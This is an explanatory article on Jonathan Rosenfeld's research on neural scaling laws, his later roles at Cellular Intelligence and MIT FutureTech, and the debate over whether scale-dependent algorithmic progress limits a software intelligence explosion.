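Rosenfeld split CIFAR-10 into two parts. He trained a small network, the teacher, on the first part and used it to label the photographs in the second. He then trained other networks, the students, on those labels, varying their width and the number of photographs. The teacher's labels counted as correct by definition, even where it had misclassified a photograph. The four widest students were at least as wide as the teacher and had the same design, so they could have copied it exactly. The largest had 64 times as many parameters as the teacher.

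The students' error fell as a power law with more data and then levelled off, with no threshold at which it vanished. The 2019 formula fitted the results well. Since the wide students had no realizability error and the labels had no noise, Rosenfeld attributed the power law to uncertainty and the plateau to learning deficiency. He called the result "quite embarrassing (and encouraging)" because it suggested that deep learning was far from the lowest error it could reach.

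The experiment shows that a power law and a plateau can appear even when the model is able to represent the truth. The rest of the inference is weaker because it works by elimination, which requires a complete list of sources, and Rosenfeld allows that he may have missed one. It also rests on one dataset and one network design, and he says only that he suspects the same holds in general. Learning deficiency, as he defines it, could be checked directly by testing whether the students failed to fit their own training labels, but the chapter gives only their error on the teacher's task. If the plateau came from poor training, better settings might have lowered it.

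### Other explanations of the power law

By the time he submitted the thesis, a more exact theory was available. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, while photographs lie on something like a curved surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions, $k$, than the space of inputs. With $n$ training examples on the manifold, the typical distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as $n^{-1/k}$, so halving it takes $2^k$ times as much data. If both the true function and the learned one are smooth, the error depends on this distance and so falls as a power law in $n$. For a network that approximates the function by flat pieces, the exponent is about $4/k$, or 0.1 when $k$ is 40.

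This gives a value for the exponent, which Rosenfeld does not attempt in the thesis. The prediction held for artificial teacher-student tasks, but Bahri and colleagues found the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. They apply the same argument to network size, since more parameters divide the surface into smaller pieces. In the thesis's terms, the error from limited network size is realizability error, to which Rosenfeld gives a minor role. He presents the theory as later support for his account of uncertainty, but notes that it cannot explain his plateau because it assumes that the network fits all its training data.

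Other researchers look for the source of the power law in the data itself. Rosenfeld rejects that idea in his thesis because the pattern appeared in every case tested. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that the error follows a power law because the skills' frequency of use does. The paper compares its prediction with exponents from Rosenfeld's 2019 experiments. Most fall on the predicted side, but the paper concludes that the evidence is too messy to decide. Brill (2024) derives both the skills explanation and the manifold explanation from one model of how data cluster in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, but concedes that it is "unclear why neural scaling laws exist".

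A small experiment in *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) also suggests that structure in the task matters. A network showed a power law when its inputs were waves of increasing frequency, with the strength of each wave falling as a power of its frequency. A standard network trained on the raw input showed no power law. The pattern may therefore be common because natural datasets share a structure, which makes Rosenfeld's argument from universality doubtful.

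### Nyquist learners

The last chapter of the thesis is openly conjectural. If uncertainty causes the power law, removing the uncertainty would break the law. Rosenfeld looked to signal processing for a way to do this. The Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem applies to band-limited signals, which contain no frequency above some limit. Sampling at twice that limit is enough to reconstruct the whole signal exactly, including the parts between the samples. A CD can store music as 44,100 numbers per second because people hear almost nothing above 20,000 cycles per second.

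Rosenfeld proposed that something similar holds for learning. His "neural sampling conjecture" is that if the correct label varies over the data manifold in a band-limited way, a finite number of random examples is enough to recover the true function everywhere. His band-limited data hypothesis is that natural tasks meet this condition. Ordinary networks do not use this limit, so he defined a Nyquist learner as an algorithm that restricts how fast the learned function can vary over the manifold. Past a certain dataset size, such a learner would need more data only to average out noise, and any other remaining error would come from the model or its training.

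Rosenfeld proves neither step in the thesis. The first is plausible in simple cases. On a circle, a function made of waves with up to $K$ cycles has $2K+1$ unknown coefficients, so $2K+1$ exact measurements at different points determine it. But higher dimensions could require an enormous number of examples. Four samples in each direction of a 20-dimensional manifold come to $4^{20}$, about a trillion. The second step is problematic for classification, because a label that jumps from "cat" to "dog" at a boundary contains arbitrarily high frequencies. The step would have to apply to something smoother, such as the probability of each label.

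The idea had a precedent in *A New Perspective on Machine Learning* (2019), which asserts that all real data come from band-limited functions. Its result for neural networks gives zero error only as the number of examples goes to infinity, whereas Rosenfeld wanted a finite number to be enough. *A function space analysis of finite neural networks* (2020) supports his view that ordinary networks don't take advantage of band-limited data. Even when the data came from a band-limited function of one variable, the squared error still followed a power law, though a fast one, falling as $1/n^3$.

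Rosenfeld described the question of how to build a Nyquist learner as open and "within grasp". Five years later, there is no public record of anyone building one. The closest later work is mathematical. It gives conditions under which a network can approximate a band-limited function from samples, and includes numerical tests on functions of one and two variables.

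## Career since 2021 and stated views on AI

Rosenfeld submitted his thesis in July 2021. According to The Org, he was vice president of data science at C2i Genomics from that month until August 2022, and then chief product officer and head of AI at Earth Force Technologies until June 2023. The Org gives no starting date for the second post. Neither company appears to have published anything about his appointment, so the evidence for both posts is a single directory entry.

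C2i Genomics, which had its headquarters in New York and a research centre in Israel, sold a blood test for monitoring cancer patients during and after treatment. In a funding announcement on the New York Genome Center's website, the company claimed that the test could detect a returning cancer months, and potentially years, earlier than existing methods. Earth Force works on forestry and land use in places prone to wildfire, including clearing vegetation that would feed a fire. Its founder, Justin Dawe, says in Harvard International Review's *Bridging Technology and Conservation* that the company started with fire because the problem is urgent and visible, and that it plans to move on to other ecosystems.

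TechAviv, an investor in his next company, describes some of his earlier career in a biography titled *Jonathan Rosenfeld, Ph.D*. TechAviv writes that his work in the Israeli military twice won the Israel Defense Prize and that he directed teams that included hundreds of engineers. The biography gives no dates, and an investor has good reason to flatter a founder.

### Somite AI, now Cellular Intelligence

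Somite AI launched in January 2024 with Rosenfeld as co-founder and chief technology officer. The chief executive, Micha Breakstone, had sold a speech-analysis company for $575 million and wanted to work on biology, though he told the biotechnology magazine GEN that he had known nothing about the field at the time. The other founders are biologists: Allon Klein, Olivier Pourquié and Cliff Tabin of Harvard Medical School, and Jay Shendure of the University of Washington.

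The company wants to grow replacement cells for patients, such as the insulin-making beta cells missing in type 1 diabetes. A stem cell can in principle become any of these replacement cells, depending on the chemical signals it receives as it matures. But according to Harvard Medical School, each signal must arrive at the right time and in the right amount, and a procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in another. Researchers can reliably produce less than 1% of known human cell types, according to GEN.

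Only about 20 signalling pathways control the process, but if each can be on or off in each of five stages, there are already $2^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{30}$. No laboratory can test more than a tiny fraction of them, so Somite is training a model to predict the results of the rest. Rosenfeld's 2019 formula also predicted a whole surface from measurements on a small part of it, though that surface had only two variables.

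No large public dataset existed for training such a model, so the company generates its own. It uses tiny capsules, developed in Klein's laboratory, that hold cells in but let nutrients and reagents through. This lets researchers expose many groups of cells to different sequences of signals at once and measure how each group responds. Klein and colleagues described the capsules in *Science*. The company's larger claims have less support. In Biohub's *Somite AI announces Series A to revolutionize cell therapy*, Breakstone says the method is 1,000 times as efficient as existing ones and predicts an "AlphaFold moment", a reference to the AI system that predicts protein shapes. The full model was still unfinished when he spoke to GEN.

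The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2025), one of the investors, announced the company's Series A funding round on 14 May 2025. Khosla Ventures led the round, which raised more than $47 million and brought the company's total funding to $62 million. The company changed its name to Cellular Intelligence on 7 January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Cellular Intelligence* (2026). In May the drug maker Novo Nordisk led a further round of undisclosed size.

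Cellular Intelligence (2026) announced in August that Arjun Raj, a specialist in single-cell biology, had become its chief scientific officer. Gioino (2026) reported in *Moderna's Bob Langer and AI pioneer Yann LeCun join board* that LeCun, an AI researcher, and Robert Langer, a co-founder of Moderna, had joined the company's scientific advisory board in September. Langer told Gioino that the company's model had beaten existing ones in early internal benchmarks, including on cancer cells, which it had never trained on. The company is also testing its models on a Novo Nordisk drug for Parkinson's disease, which should be more informative than its own benchmarks.

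Rosenfeld probably still holds his post. The latest dated record is from 21 August 2026, when the company directory Startupim listed him as chief technology officer and co-founder.

Cellular Intelligence uses his earlier research in presenting itself. In a job advertisement for a *Senior / Principal Computational Biologist*, the company lists among its founders the head of MIT's Fundamental AI group, who "pioneered the foundational research on scaling laws". His colleagues at MIT call him "one of the pioneers", a description that allows for others, including Hestness's group.

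### The Fundamental AI group

Rosenfeld returned to MIT at almost the same time as Somite launched. According to The Org, he became head of the Fundamental AI group at MIT FutureTech in February 2024. Neil Thompson, a former professor of innovation and strategy at MIT's business school, directs FutureTech, and its staff are computer scientists, engineers and economists.

In a notice seeking the group's founding members, MIT FutureTech set out two lines of research. One is about what the limits of performance are, how far current systems are from them, and what it would take to close the gap. These questions come almost directly from Rosenfeld's thesis, where he asked whether what deep learning could achieve had a limit and whether the field was close to it.

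The other line is about safety. Its main question is whether, and under what circumstances, anyone can predict, before training a system, that it will be safe. The notice also includes the question of what the answer would mean for controlling more capable systems. The successful candidate would run experiments on how safety and robustness change with scale, build environments for testing AI agents, and develop tools for evaluating alignment techniques, which are methods of making a system behave as its developers intend.

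This extends the 2019 paper's idea from error to safety, which is a much harder problem. Generalization error is a single number that falls smoothly as networks grow, but safety has no agreed measure. A dangerous behaviour might also be absent from every small model, which would leave no curve to extrapolate.

FutureTech said in the notice that it was one of the ten largest recipients of grants for AI governance and global catastrophic risk from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It nevertheless offered a salary of $65,000 to $75,000, for which it apologised.

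### Where gains in efficiency come from

In the FutureTech paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied which inventions had reduced the computing power needed to train language models. Rosenfeld is fifth of the seven authors. Hans Gundlach led the project, and Rosenfeld contributed advice, figure design and editing, so the findings belong to the group more than to him. Gundlach and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

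Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Rosenfeld and his coauthors replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Most changes accounted for less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, accounted for a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for other inventions brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

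Their explanation is that some inventions become more valuable as computation grows. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ for the old algorithm and as $B\,C^{-\beta}$ for the new one, where $C$ is the computation. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the new algorithm reduces the computation needed to match the old one at $C$:

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

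The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and it grows with scale if $\beta$ is larger. With invented values of 0.08 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for $\beta$, the gain grows tenfold whenever the computation grows 100,000-fold.

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. A Transformer without the post-2017 improvements, by contrast, had nearly the same exponent as a modern one. They also calculated the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing computation between network size and data with Chinchilla's, and found that it too grows with scale. Extrapolating everything to the computation of a large training run in 2023 gave these figures:

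| Change | Reduction in computation | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. It also depends on a very long extrapolation from small networks and is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, although the two largest items still made up most of the total when the authors changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. A harder problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. The authors acknowledge that better training settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper and the gap smaller.

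They also show that the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline model. Their example is a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network runs on each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The example assumes a constant gain from mixture of experts, which they took from other studies. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper, objected that such comparisons underestimate the gain unless each design gets the amount of data that suits it. If the gain does grow with scale, efficiency would also grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

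### The debate over scale-dependent algorithms

The paper soon became part of a debate about whether AI could speed up its own development. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve the algorithms of their successors faster and faster, even without more computing hardware. Their main evidence is past algorithmic progress. But if much of that progress depended on growing computation, it would have been slower on fixed hardware.

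In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite Gundlach's work for the possibility that a shortage of computation for training could hold back AI capabilities. They roughly calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% and rising.

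They report that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and the target stayed fixed, so neither the switch from LSTMs to Transformers nor a larger training budget can account for this. Some of the gain may have come after 2023, where the FutureTech study ends, or from better training data, which the study did not test. Still, the figure is evidence that progress at modest scale has been faster than the study implies.

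Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the basic point but thinks its effect is small. His test uses a ratio, $r$, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An explosion requires $r$ to exceed a threshold, which is 1 in his illustration. Growth in computation inflates the numerator by an amount that depends on how companies measure efficiency.

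He gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains one model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and another with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. For a fair test, the company should run the new algorithms at the 2025 scale. The old algorithms might then need $2.5\times10^{25}$ operations to match that result, which makes the gain 2.5-fold.

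The bias is modest because the company compares models only a year apart, whereas the FutureTech study covers a decade of rapidly growing budgets, so the two positions are compatible. But in logarithmic terms, the correction in Davidson's example lowers $r$ by about a quarter, which would matter little if $r$ were 3 but would be decisive if it were 1.2. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

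### Views on cost and safety

Rosenfeld's views on the direction of AI are mostly in the introduction to his thesis. Besides complaining about trial and error and the limits of cheaper chips, he argued that rising costs concentrate research in organisations rich enough to pay them. He thought these organisations suffer too, because expensive experiments slow their own work. He also raised the environmental harm of so much computing.

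The FutureTech paper gives a further reason to expect concentration. If the most valuable inventions work best at large scale, a company with a large budget gains more from the same published idea than a university does. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved efficiency at small scale only about 20-fold since 2012, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in a decade. A small laboratory may also miss an important idea, because the idea's advantage might not show up in the experiments the laboratory can afford.

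Rosenfeld also argued that rising costs make safety checks more expensive, but he gave no figures. The argument is convincing where fixing a fault means retraining the model, since a developer can then afford fewer attempts. It is weaker for testing, which only requires running the finished model and can be cheap even when training was expensive.

Rosenfeld's remedy, using scaling laws to predict performance, has probably had mixed effects on the concentration of AI development in rich laboratories. A scaling law lets a small laboratory skip some exploratory runs, but it also gives a rich one a reason to pay for a much larger model, as Kaplan's law did. Neither Rosenfeld's thesis nor his employers' descriptions of him include his views on AI timelines, catastrophic risk or regulation.
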